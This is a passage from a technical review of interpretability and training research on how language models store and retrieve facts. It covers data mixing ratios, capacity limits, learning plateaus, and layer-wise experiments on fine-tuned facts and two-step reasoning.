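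They fine-tuned two copies of each of four models, one on the full set to get a conflicted model and one on the set without the second biographies to get a clean model. They repeated this with real subjects, using texts in which they had replaced the right value with a wrong one.

With the logit lens, the two versions of GPT-2 XL looked almost the same until layer 40 of 48. From there, the clean model became more certain of its answer and the conflicted model less certain. The other three models showed the same pattern. Pham and colleagues conclude that conflicts arise in the last few layers, but the lens only shows where a conflict becomes readable, which could be later than where it arises.

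They then used patching between models to find the parts that carry the conflict. In cases where the conflicted model gave the value from the second biography, they replaced attention outputs at the end of the prompt with those from the clean model. They patched either the best single layer or the 30 heads that contributed most to the unwanted value, which could be in different layers. The table shows how often this switched the answer to the value in the first biography.

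| Model | Best layer, invented people | Best layer, real subjects | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The best layer was always close to the output, such as layer 44 in GPT-2 XL for invented people. But 30 heads from several layers worked better than all the heads of one layer, which has about as many, so the choice between the two values doesn't happen in a single layer.

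Real subjects were harder to switch in every model. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining had already exposed the models to both values in many uncontrolled ways. They found fewer heads that supported only one of the two values for real subjects than for invented people.

They also looked for heads that handle conflicts in general. The best candidates ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts. Patching these heads switched only 5% to 52% of answers for invented people and 3% to 29% for real subjects. Pham and colleagues think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve the two values and the stronger signal determines the answer, but they note that a more thorough search could find a shared mechanism.

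These results don't show where the model stores the two universities, because the interventions changed only attention at the last position. Earlier work had already suggested that late heads extract the answer there. Both values could be stored in the feed-forward weights of much earlier layers.

### Why a change between checkpoints cannot be credited to the data mixture

Most of these comparisons changed several things at once. From one OLMo-7B checkpoint to the next, the model trained on more tokens and on different documents. Ou and colleagues trained their models on new facts, in a new style of text that was repeated many times. Post-training changes the data, the prompt format and often the training objective. Any of these changes could be the reason a circuit moves.

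In the last stage of OLMo-2-1B's pretraining, for example, the developers switched to curated data and lowered the learning rate at the same time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how consistently the model used the same components across different examples of a task. On a task about copying colours, consistency rose from at most 15% to 30–33%. On a task about working out which person a sentence refers to, it fell from around 19–26% to 7%. The curated data, the lower learning rate or the extra training could have caused these shifts.

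To isolate the effect of the mixture, researchers would have to train copies of one checkpoint for the same number of steps with the same settings, changing only the proportions of the data. Pham and colleagues come closest to this. Their clean and conflicted models had the same starting point and differed only in the second biographies. Removing those biographies also changed how often each person appeared, but a clean model that kept the original frequencies gave nearly identical patching results, so it is reasonable to attribute the late uncertainty to the contradictions. However, Pham and colleagues did not vary the share of contradictory biographies, so their experiment doesn't show how the proportions affect where a model stores either value.

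## How the proportions of pretraining data decide which facts are stored

Researchers can isolate the effect of a data mixture by training small models from scratch on invented facts. They then know how often each fact appeared in training, and the model cannot have seen it anywhere else. Most of these experiments use biographies of made-up people, as Ou and colleagues did in their study of continued pretraining.

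### Two bits per parameter

The proportions of the data matter partly because a model has room for only so many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured that limit in bits. Suppose each person attended one of 300 universities, picked at random. A model that knows nothing about a person gives the right university a probability of 1/300, and learning it for certain takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. A model that gives it a probability of one half still lacks one bit, so it has stored 7.2. In their dataset, a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender came to 47.6 bits. Adding up what the model has learned about everyone, including which names exist, gives its capacity ratio:

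Capacity ratio = bits of facts learned / number of parameters

They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, the peak ratio was about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly 4 million of these people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

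*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates a higher limit of 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on random data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats this result and the lower one as a range of 2 to 4 bits. The cause of the gap is unclear. Varied wording in the biographies probably isn't the cause, because Allen-Zhu and Li found a slightly lower capacity when each person had only one fixed biography.

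The capacity experiments also give limited evidence about where facts are stored. Models without any feed-forward layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, which agrees with Nichani and colleagues' proof that attention can store facts. With 100 appearances, removing those layers cut the bits stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. In models near their capacity limit, removing the last of L layers could destroy much more than 1/L of the knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that individual layers do not hold separate shares of the facts. But they give no figures for this test, and the last layer may also help to read out facts stored in earlier layers.

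### What low-value data does to capacity

Much ordinary pretraining text contains few facts worth storing. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took only one-eighth of the training tokens from the useful biographies. The rest were "junk", which in most runs meant biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so many that the model saw each one too rarely to learn much about them. The table compares the capacity for useful facts with that of a model trained without junk that saw each fact 100 times.

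| Junk | Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million people | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | 2 times lower |
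| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | Unchanged |

In the first row, the useful facts appeared exactly as often as in the run without junk, so the junk itself caused the loss. The fourth row understates the loss because a model that sees each fact 1,000 times without junk stores 2 bits per parameter, twice the baseline. At equal exposure, junk reduces the amount stored by a factor of about 2.6.

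Repetitive junk did no harm, presumably because the model soon learned it and then made few errors for training to correct. The marker in the last two rows is a special token at the start of each useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model receives no advance signal that the marked text is worth learning.

### A threshold in the mixing ratio

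Random junk contains almost nothing that a model can learn, so longer training repaired most of the damage, but a larger model can always learn more from web text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages. They trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and varied the mixing ratio r, the share of tokens from the biographies.

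Each biography contained five facts. The sentences came in a new order each time, and each sentence used one of five wordings. To test a fact, the model had to complete the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and only an exact match counted as correct.

A 410-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, had near-zero accuracy at mixing ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but about 80% at 0.4. In a similar run at 0.3, the model scored 0.45%, compared with 0.44% for random guessing. A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies stayed near zero up to 0.25 and improved steadily above 0.3.

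Model size had a threshold too. At a fixed ratio, accuracy stayed near zero until the models passed a certain size, then rose quickly to more than 60%. This threshold was lower when the biographies made up more of the data.

The models did not run out of space. The 320,000 biographies contain roughly 15 million bits, not counting the names, while a model with 70 million parameters can store about 140 million bits, assuming 2 bits per parameter.

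Nor did longer training help much. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70M model 16 times as long and the 410M model 4 times as long, and both stayed near zero. By then, the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. (The paper gives these two counts the other way round, but its token totals imply this order.)

They also measured how long the 70M model needed to reach a given accuracy. As the ratio r fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the time grew roughly in proportion to 1/r, as it would if the model needed to see each fact a fixed number of times. Below 0.4, the time grew much faster. At 0.25, it was more than twice the time extrapolated from an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios.

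The pattern held across several batch sizes and learning rates. It also appeared in the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but these were trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively, with at most 20,000 biographies, so the evidence is strongest for small models.

These experiments use recall to measure whether a model has stored the biographies. Gu and colleagues did not trace, patch or edit anything inside the models, so the results do not show which layers store the biographies.

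### Storing what lowers the loss most

Training reduces the loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the tokens that come next. Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by assuming that a well-trained model uses its limited capacity in the way that minimizes the total loss.

Suppose that storing a bit about the biographies reduces the loss by 2 units, while storing the next bit about web text reduces it by 3. If all the biographical facts are equally common, every bit about them reduces the loss by the same amount, so the best use of capacity is to store web text and none of the biographies. A larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text, so its next bit there may reduce the loss by only 1 unit. It then does better to store biographies until it has stored them all. Going from storing no biographies to storing all of them therefore takes only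 as much extra capacity as the biographies need.

Comparing the two savings gives the threshold. Let M be the model's capacity in bits and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies.

1. One bit about a fact reduces the loss on the biographies by p. They make up a share r of the mixture, so the total loss falls by r·p.
2. Loss on web text typically falls with model size as A/M^α plus a constant, where A and α are numbers fitted to the data. One more bit therefore reduces it by αA/M^(α+1), and reduces the total loss by (1 − r) times that amount.
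3. Storing biographies is worthwhile when the first saving is larger:

r·p > (1 − r)·αA / M^(α+1)

At small mixing ratios, 1 − r is close to 1, which gives the critical ratio:

r_crit ∝ 1 / (p·M^(α+1))

Gu and colleagues estimated α as 0.283 from their models' loss on web text. A model ten times larger therefore needs a ratio about 19 times smaller (10^1.283). If the smaller model needs 2% biographies, the larger one needs about 0.1%. The approximation is less accurate at high ratios. If the smaller model needs 30%, the full inequality gives 2.2% for the larger one, about 14 times smaller.

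Since r·p is a fact's frequency in the whole mixture, the formula also gives a minimum frequency for storing a fact, proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A large model should store facts that are too rare for a small one, even if both train on the same data.

### How well the formula fits

Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different frequencies and made them 1% of the training data. For each model size, they found the frequency below which accuracy was under 80%. That frequency fell as a power law of model size with an exponent of 1.152, close to the predicted 1.283. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can store facts that are about 14 times rarer.

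The main experiments fit the formula less well. The 410M model has about six times the capacity of the 70M model, but it had four times as many biographies to learn, so each one appeared a quarter as often. If the smaller model's threshold is 0.3, the formula predicts a threshold of about 0.15 for the larger one. But the larger model learned almost nothing at 0.2, even with four times the training.

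The theory describes fully trained models, and 200 appearances per biography may have been too few to fully train the 410M model. If so, the 410M result partly reflects slow learning, and the 70M result, with 3,000 appearances, is better evidence that capacity matters. Even the 70M result doesn't show whether the model would never learn the facts or would learn them after an impractically long time.

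Gu and colleagues tested real facts with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each subject appears in web text. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity a subject needed for a model to reach 60% accuracy generally fell as model size increased, again roughly following a power law, with a slope that differed between families. From the trend across 30 models, they estimated that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

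Real models may not show such a sudden jump. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and found an S-shaped curve, with a floor where models invent references, then a gradual rise to a ceiling. Model size and topic frequency together explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Each fact could still have its own threshold, because facts differ in difficulty and frequency, and averaging over many thresholds gives a smooth curve. Gu and colleagues also expect jumps to be less visible in mixed data such as Wikipedia.

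How often a fact appears in the training data doesn't fully determine whether a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. Models forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times between checkpoints, and learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times.

In the largest models, storage may no longer be the main limit on recalling commonly tested facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts in its tests. Without reasoning first, the models still failed to recall 26% to 34% of them.

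This dependence on size complicates the choice of training data because developers often test mixtures on small models, where a source could appear useless even if it would work well in a large one. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) builds on the allocation argument by including model size in a formula that predicts loss from the mixture. It reports better predictions than methods that fit size and mixture separately. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) applies a similar limit to the information shared between rules and isolated facts.

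### Subsampling and compact restatement

Raising the mixing ratio is the simplest way to get above the threshold, but it leaves a smaller share of the training data for everything else. For the 410M model, a ratio of 0.3 lowered average accuracy on five general tests by 2.1 percentage points, and the model still hadn't learned the biographies.

Gu and colleagues instead raised the frequency of each fact within its source. One way is to delete some of the biographies at random. If half are gone and the ratio stays the same, each remaining one appears twice as often. The table shows the results at a ratio of 0.2:

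| Share of biographies kept | Number kept | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 320,000 | 23.5% |
| 50% | 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 56.25% | 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 62.5% | 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 1,280,000 | 0.4% |

The accuracies seem to cover all 1.28 million people, including the deleted ones, since keeping 25% of them gives an accuracy just below 25%. If so, the model learned nearly everyone it saw in the first row and about 70% of them in the third. Adding another 80,000 people made it lose almost everything. In the first three rows, accuracy on the general tests fell by only 0.9 to 1.1 points.

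Subsampling also worked in continued pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model. At a ratio of 0.2, the model scored 0.4% with all 2.56 million biographies and 32.9% with half of them.

A repeat of the test used real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, each with ten paraphrases of its first paragraph. In a 410M model at a ratio of 0.1, keeping only half of the biographies led to four times as many correct birth dates. The drawback is that the model cannot learn about the people left out.

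Compact restatement avoids this by keeping every biography and adding short records of the form "Bio: N [name] B [birth date] O [occupation]". These state the same facts in far fewer tokens, so each fact can appear more often. Gu and colleagues kept the overall ratio at 0.1 and added records equal to 10% of the original dataset's tokens, which gave four times as many correct birth dates. Adding 30% gave 20 times as many.

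A modest rise in the frequency of birth dates may have been enough. The dataset has about 1,650 tokens per person and states each person's birth date at least 11 times, counting paraphrases. If a birth-date record takes 20 tokens, adding enough of them to make the dataset 30% larger makes birth dates about two and a half times as frequent per token.

The test prompted for birth dates in an ordinary sentence, so the models could use what they learned from the records in another format. But the records contain the tested fact and omit a person's other achievements, which now make up a slightly smaller share of the mixture. The method therefore requires someone to decide in advance which facts matter.

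Deleting data can also help when the training data contains more facts than a model can store. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that models then store fewer facts than they have room for, especially if some facts are much more common than others. The researchers used the training loss to choose data, limiting the number of facts and evening out their frequencies. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters trained this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

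### The plateau before facts are learned

Even without web text, a model doesn't start storing individual facts immediately. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models, mostly 8-layer transformers with 44 million parameters, on biographies alone. They tested the model on each person's facts using sentences it had not seen for that person.

Learning went through three phases. The model first learned which answers are possible, such as the names of the universities, but not which answer goes with which person. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time at the level of a model that knows only these general patterns. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. It also appeared at other model sizes and in a recurrent model, which does not use attention.

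Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to a missing recall circuit. The attention link that moves information from the name to the answer's position also carries the training signal back to the name when the answer is wrong. Until this link exists, much of that signal goes to irrelevant words, and the feed-forward layers are slow to associate the name with its facts.

They tested this in three steps:

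1. Train a model and save copies at different points.
2. Start again from the same initial weights, but replace the new model's attention weights with those that a saved copy computes for the same text.
3. Measure how quickly the new model learns.

The new model had no plateau when it used attention from after the plateau. When it used attention from step 500 or 1,000, it learned more slowly than with untrained attention, probably because early attention focuses on words such as "born in" rather than on the name.

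This is good evidence that attention limits learning during the plateau. The evidence for the particular circuit is correlational, because it shows only that attention from the answer's position to the name increased over the same period. The order also fits the deep-to-shallow pattern that Ou and colleagues reported.

A plateau could explain some of the zeros in Gu and colleagues' experiments, since a model still on its plateau also scores no better than guessing, but it can't easily explain all of them. In Zucchet and colleagues' standard run, each of 64,000 people appeared only about 32 times, yet the model left the plateau and learned many of their facts. Gu and colleagues' 70M model at a ratio of 0.2 still scored no better than guessing after about 3,000 appearances, so the web text must have prevented the learning or slowed it greatly. Tracking the attention to names in such a model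 could show whether the circuit had formed.

### Uneven data and the order of training

Some people appear far more often than others in real text. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the i-th person's frequency proportional to 1/i^s. With s = 0, everyone appears equally often. With s = 1, the first person appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth.

Moderately uneven data shortened the plateau, with the best values of s between 0.6 and 0.8. The model seems to see the frequent people often enough to build the recall circuit, which then works for everyone else. Once the circuit exists, equal frequencies are better, because the rarest people take the longest to learn. The best mixture was therefore more uneven when training was short or the number of people was large. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that uneven data worsens results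 when a model lacks space, because the models in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments mainly lacked training time.

Changing the mixture during training gives both benefits. A model trained first on a small group of people and then on all 128,000 equally reached an accuracy of 94.9%. Another model, trained on only 83,000 people throughout, learned 97.7% of their facts, but that would be only 63.3% of the facts about all 128,000. The order of the training data can therefore affect how much a model stores, even when the data and the length of training allow it to learn nearly everything.

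### Damage from learning new people

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on 64,000 people on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people, but some of the old facts survived even when the average loss was close to that of a model that had learned none of them.

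The model also began fine-tuning with confident wrong answers about the new people. During pretraining, it had started to make up facts about unfamiliar names at about the same time as it learned real facts, so fine-tuning had to undo these guesses first. Replaying the original biographies reduced the final loss and helped the model recover, but did not prevent the initial drop.

Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the model was still attending to the names. Zucchet and colleagues then reproduced the main results in a small network with one hidden layer and no attention, which had learned 8,192 key-value pairs. They conclude that new facts mainly damage the associations in the feed-forward layers. The small network shows that such interference is enough to cause the collapse. But stable attention patterns don't fully rule out damage elsewhere, because the weights that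 determine what information attention moves can change while the patterns stay the same.

Further training on people already in the model's training data did not cause the same collapse. In another run, 8,000 of the 128,000 people had appeared eight times as often as the rest, and the model's accuracy on facts about the other 120,000 was only about 50%. Fine-tuning on those 120,000 people raised it to nearly 70%.

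## How the wording of training text changes the layers that store a fact

The mixing experiments varied how often a fact appears in training. Wording matters too, because a model can learn different things from two texts that express the same triple. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) compared two kinds of wording and checked which layers' weights the model's answers depended on.

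In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) found that models tend to favor words that often appear together in the training data over the correct answer. For example, a model may name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" and "Canada" often appear together. This finding led Zhang and colleagues to suspect that some correct answers also come from words appearing together. A model could learn that "Paris" appears with "France" and "capital" without learning how they are related.

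### A plain statement and a colour puzzle

They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and gave each capital a famous animal. Andoria's capital is Copperton, for instance, and Copperton is famous for its lion. They then wrote the facts in two ways:

- Narrative text states each fact directly, in ten wordings, such as "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria."
- Referencing text identifies the capital only through a temporary property. One passage might read: "Salton is coloured red. Greystone is coloured blue. Copperton is coloured green. Northbridge is coloured yellow. The capital city of Andoria is coloured green."

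The wrong cities and the colours are random. To predict the last colour in a new passage, a model has to know that Copperton is the capital, find it in the passage and copy its colour. With narrative text, it only has to produce "Copperton" after "Andoria", or the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues describe referencing text as free of statistical co-occurrence, because wrong cities also appear next to the country. This is true within a single passage but not across the training set. If each passage includes three wrong cities drawn from the other 19, each wrong city appears in about 16% of Andoria's passages, while Copperton appears in all of them. The more important difference is probably what the model has to predict.

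### Does the word "not" change the answer?

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 7B on each text and computed two ratios:

Comparison ratio = P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city after the same words)

Negation ratio = P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that knows the fact should score above 1 on both ratios. If it has only linked the words, the comparison ratio should be high but the negation ratio should be close to 1, since both prompts include Andoria and its capital. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results as logarithms, so 0 means a ratio of 1.

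| Model | Comparison, narrative | Comparison, referencing | Negation, narrative | Negation, referencing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.6 | 2.1 | 0.003 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.9 | 6.5 | 0.0002 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.1 | 4.5 | 0.0003 | 1.6 |

If these are natural logarithms, Llama 3 8B made Copperton about 800,000 times as probable as another city after narrative training, and adding "not" changed its probability by only 0.3%. After referencing training, Copperton was about 8 times as probable as another city, and adding "not" made it 30 times less probable.

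Adding "not" clearly had no effect on the completions of the models trained on narrative text, but this could have a simpler cause than missing knowledge. None of the narrative sentences contain a negation, so the models may have learned to complete them so strongly that one new word made no difference. Measuring the effect of "not" on a fact from pretraining, such as the capital of France, would help, but the paper gives no ratios for real facts.

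### What the models could do with the facts

Question answering gives a more direct test. Simple questions ask for a country's capital or a city's famous animal, and reversed questions give the capital or animal and ask for the country or city. Comparison questions ask, for example, which of two cities' famous animals runs faster, so guessing would get about half right. Two-step questions, such as "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?", require the model to combine two facts when the prompt doesn't name the capital, Copperton.

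| Model and training text | Simple | Two-step | Reversed | Comparing animals | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, narrative | 100% | 38.8% | 52.5% | 65.0% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, referencing | 100% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 84.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, narrative | 100% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 61.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, referencing | 97.5% | 91.2% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
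| Gemma 7B, narrative | 100% | 36.2% | 49.9% | 55.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 7B, referencing | 95.0% | 81.2% | 92.5% | 68.0% | 98.8% |

Simple questions therefore don't reveal the large difference between the two kinds of training. The larger Llama model did no better than the smaller one after narrative training, so increasing model size alone doesn't solve the problem.

The colour passages may not account for all of the improvement, though. The other two of the three templates for referencing text are multiple-choice questions about the capital, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the multiple-choice score is meaningless for a model trained on such questions. Training on questions could improve the other scores too, since Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, found that models generalise much better from question-and-answer text than from article-style text. Results from training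 on the colour passages alone would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues don't report any.

The term "co-occurrence" seems too broad for what Llama 3 8B learned. Narrative text contains sentences in both orders, including "Copperton is the capital of Andoria", so a model that had learned which words belong together should do well on reversed questions. Llama 3 8B got only 52.5% of them right.

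Referencing text also worked better than plain statements for real facts, but by a smaller margin. On MQuAKE-T, a set of recent changes to Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B answered 27.4% of multi-step questions before fine-tuning, 61.3% after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on referencing text. Many of these facts weren't new to the model, which already answered 81.3% of the simple questions before fine-tuning.

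### Resetting the weight changes layer by layer

To find out where the models stored the facts, Zhang and colleagues removed the changes that fine-tuning had made:

1. Fine-tune the model and measure its accuracy.
2. Return the last layer to its pretrained weights, then the last two layers, and so on down to the first. Measure accuracy after each reset.
3. Start again from the fine-tuned model and reset the layers in the opposite order, from the first to the last.
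4. Compare the layers at which accuracy falls.

Suppose a nine-layer model stores a fact as changes to layers 4, 5 and 6 and needs all three. When the reset starts at the top, accuracy holds while layers 9, 8 and 7 are reset, then falls at layer 6. When it starts at the bottom, accuracy falls at layer 4. The two drops identify the last and first layers that store the fact.

The direction of each drop matters because redundant storage would give a different pattern. If layers 2 and 8 each held a full copy of the fact, accuracy would drop only when a reset from the top reached layer 2 or a reset from the bottom reached layer 8.

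In all three models, the simple answers learned from narrative text depended mainly on the middle layers. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of layers, even after narrative training. After referencing training, the simple answers also depended on the lowest third, as did answers to the two-step questions and the animal comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models store co-occurrence in the middle layers and "true factual associations" only in the lowest third. They didn't mark a layer range for tasks a model already did badly, so there is less evidence on reasoning for narrative text.

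Resetting layers to their pretrained weights can't override a fact stored elsewhere, as editing the lower layers can. But resetting an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so accuracy can fall even if the later layers store the fact, because the changes training made to them may not work with the new input. Resetting from the top avoids this problem because the earlier layers still receive the same input. If the model still answers correctly after the upper two thirds are reset, the changes in the lowest third must be enough to produce those answers when combined with the pretrained upper layers.

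However, the two-step test covers only 20 countries, so each one accounts for 5 percentage points of the score. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. During pretraining, a model may see a common fact in hundreds of wordings, and these results don't show which layers would store it then.

### Retraining after a reset of the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues also used the reset as a training method, which they call active forgetting. They suggest that narrative training stops too early because, once the middle layers can predict the sentences, the loss reaches its minimum and the lower layers get almost no further training signal. Their method trains the model on the narrative text, returns the upper two thirds of the layers to their pretrained weights, and trains the whole model on the same text again. The reset raises the loss, so the lower layers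 can continue learning from where they stopped.

For comparison, they also trained only the lowest third of the layers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column comes from training on Wikipedia articles.

| Training method | Simple, invented facts | Multiple choice, invented facts | Two-step, invented facts | Multi-step, MQuAKE-T | Multi-step, Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
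| Whole model, no reset | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% | 61.3% | 30.9% |
| Lowest third only | 100% | 51.2% | 40.5% | 59.6% | 30.1% |
| Reset and retrain | 100% | 71.3% | 51.2% | 66.2% | 33.0% |

Resetting the upper two thirds of the layers and retraining them improved results on every reasoning test. The 70B model also improved, from 35.0% to 46.2% on two-step questions about the invented facts. The gains on real text were only 1 to 5 points. A second round of training might have helped without the reset, although the researchers had already tried up to 20 epochs when choosing settings for the ordinary runs. They don't report resetting a different set of layers, so it's unclear whether the upper two thirds are the right ones to reset.

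Training only the lowest third of the layers is the most informative comparison. The model learned every simple answer but remained poor at two-step questions. If storing a fact in the lower layers made it usable for reasoning, this training should have worked at least as well as the reset. Zhang and colleagues explain that the lower layers can also learn co-occurrence when no other layers are available. The location of a change therefore doesn't determine what kind of knowledge it holds, which also matters for the claim that mixing unrelated text into fine-tuning moves facts to earlier layers.

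Wording affected the two-step score much more than the choice of layers did. The reset raised the score by 12 points, while referencing text raised it by 54.

### Usable facts in the last layers

The claim that only the lowest third stores usable facts has met a direct challenge. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model, on plain statements and tested it on questions that combine a new fact with one it already knew. The new fact could come at either step:

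- New fact first: the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then has to say which language people in John Doe's city speak.
- New fact second: the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then has to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple.

Some layers were frozen at their pretrained weights during fine-tuning, so only the others could store the new facts. The score was the number of wrong options the model ranked above the right answer. Zero is perfect, and a model that hasn't learned the facts averages more than 9.

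| Frozen layers | New fact first | New fact second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model still recalled the new facts perfectly with either the first 24 or the last 8 layers frozen. Which layers were frozen mattered only when the model had to combine facts. This makes sense if the model works through the two steps in order, because a new fact stored in the last layers is available too late for the first step but in time for the second.

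The first-step result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' account, since the first 24 layers include both their lowest third and most of the middle. The second-step result is incompatible with it, because the model used the new facts in reasoning better than it did after full fine-tuning, even though the first 24 layers were frozen and plain statements could change only the last eight. Feng and colleagues conclude that models store a new fact redundantly across many layers, and that different layers support different uses of it. They also found that this generalisation appears only at some learning rates, which may help explain why studies of plain statements disagree.

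More evidence points to later layers. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained small additions to the weights in an early, middle or late quarter of Llama-3.1-8B. For new facts, training the late quarter worked best of the three, and training the early quarter worked poorly. Training all layers worked better still, with 89.6% accuracy on direct and reworded questions. The poor early-quarter result seems to conflict with the perfect simple answers that Zhang and colleagues got from training only the lowest third. The amount of training could explain this. Ramnauth and Scassellati used eight examples per fact, a number they chose by training all layers, and early layers may need more.

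*Dynamic Weight Grafting* found that models fine-tuned on text mixing articles with questions can retrieve a learned fact by two routes. The fine-tuned weights can add the fact while the model processes the subject, or recall it at the last position. In Gemma and Llama 3, recall at the last position relied on feed-forward layers and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the network. Either route alone was sometimes enough, and using fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the subject and the last position brought accuracy close to zero. Resetting a layer changes it at every position, so a reset can't distinguish these routes.

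*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changes the late layers most and leaves the earliest ones almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because the size of a layer's change doesn't show what information the change added.

### Other reasons for failing two-step questions

Zhang and colleagues treat failure on reasoning questions as a sign that a model has learned only co-occurrence, but a model can also fail because it can't use the result of one lookup in the next.

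Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models hundreds of invented facts about people's spouses and the spouses' birthplaces, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions about single facts perfectly. It also did well on two-step questions when it could write out the intermediate name, so it could use the facts in reasoning. When it had to answer the two-step questions immediately, it did no better than chance.

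The researchers then trained the first fact of each pair into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, so that the model would reach them in the right order, but accuracy stayed at chance. If storage order had been the only problem, they would have expected about half of the answers to be right even without this step. When the second fact came from pretraining, however, a model could answer about 20% of two-step questions immediately.

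Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent the intermediate name in a form that suits output but may not work as input to another lookup. This could also explain why referencing text helps. In a colour passage, the model has to use the recalled city to search the text instead of producing its name, so training may favour a form that later steps can use. Neither study tested this idea. It also doesn't explain why narrative training gave 38.8% accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where guessing among 20 animals would give 5%, while Balesni and colleagues found nothing above chance.

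*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in an 8-layer model trained from scratch on symbols rather than natural language. The model learned every individual fact, but its two-step training examples used only some of them. It could later answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from the group used in those examples, but otherwise stayed near chance. The researchers argue that the lower layers already retrieve the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers learn only to convert it into output and never learn to look up that fact from an intermediate result.

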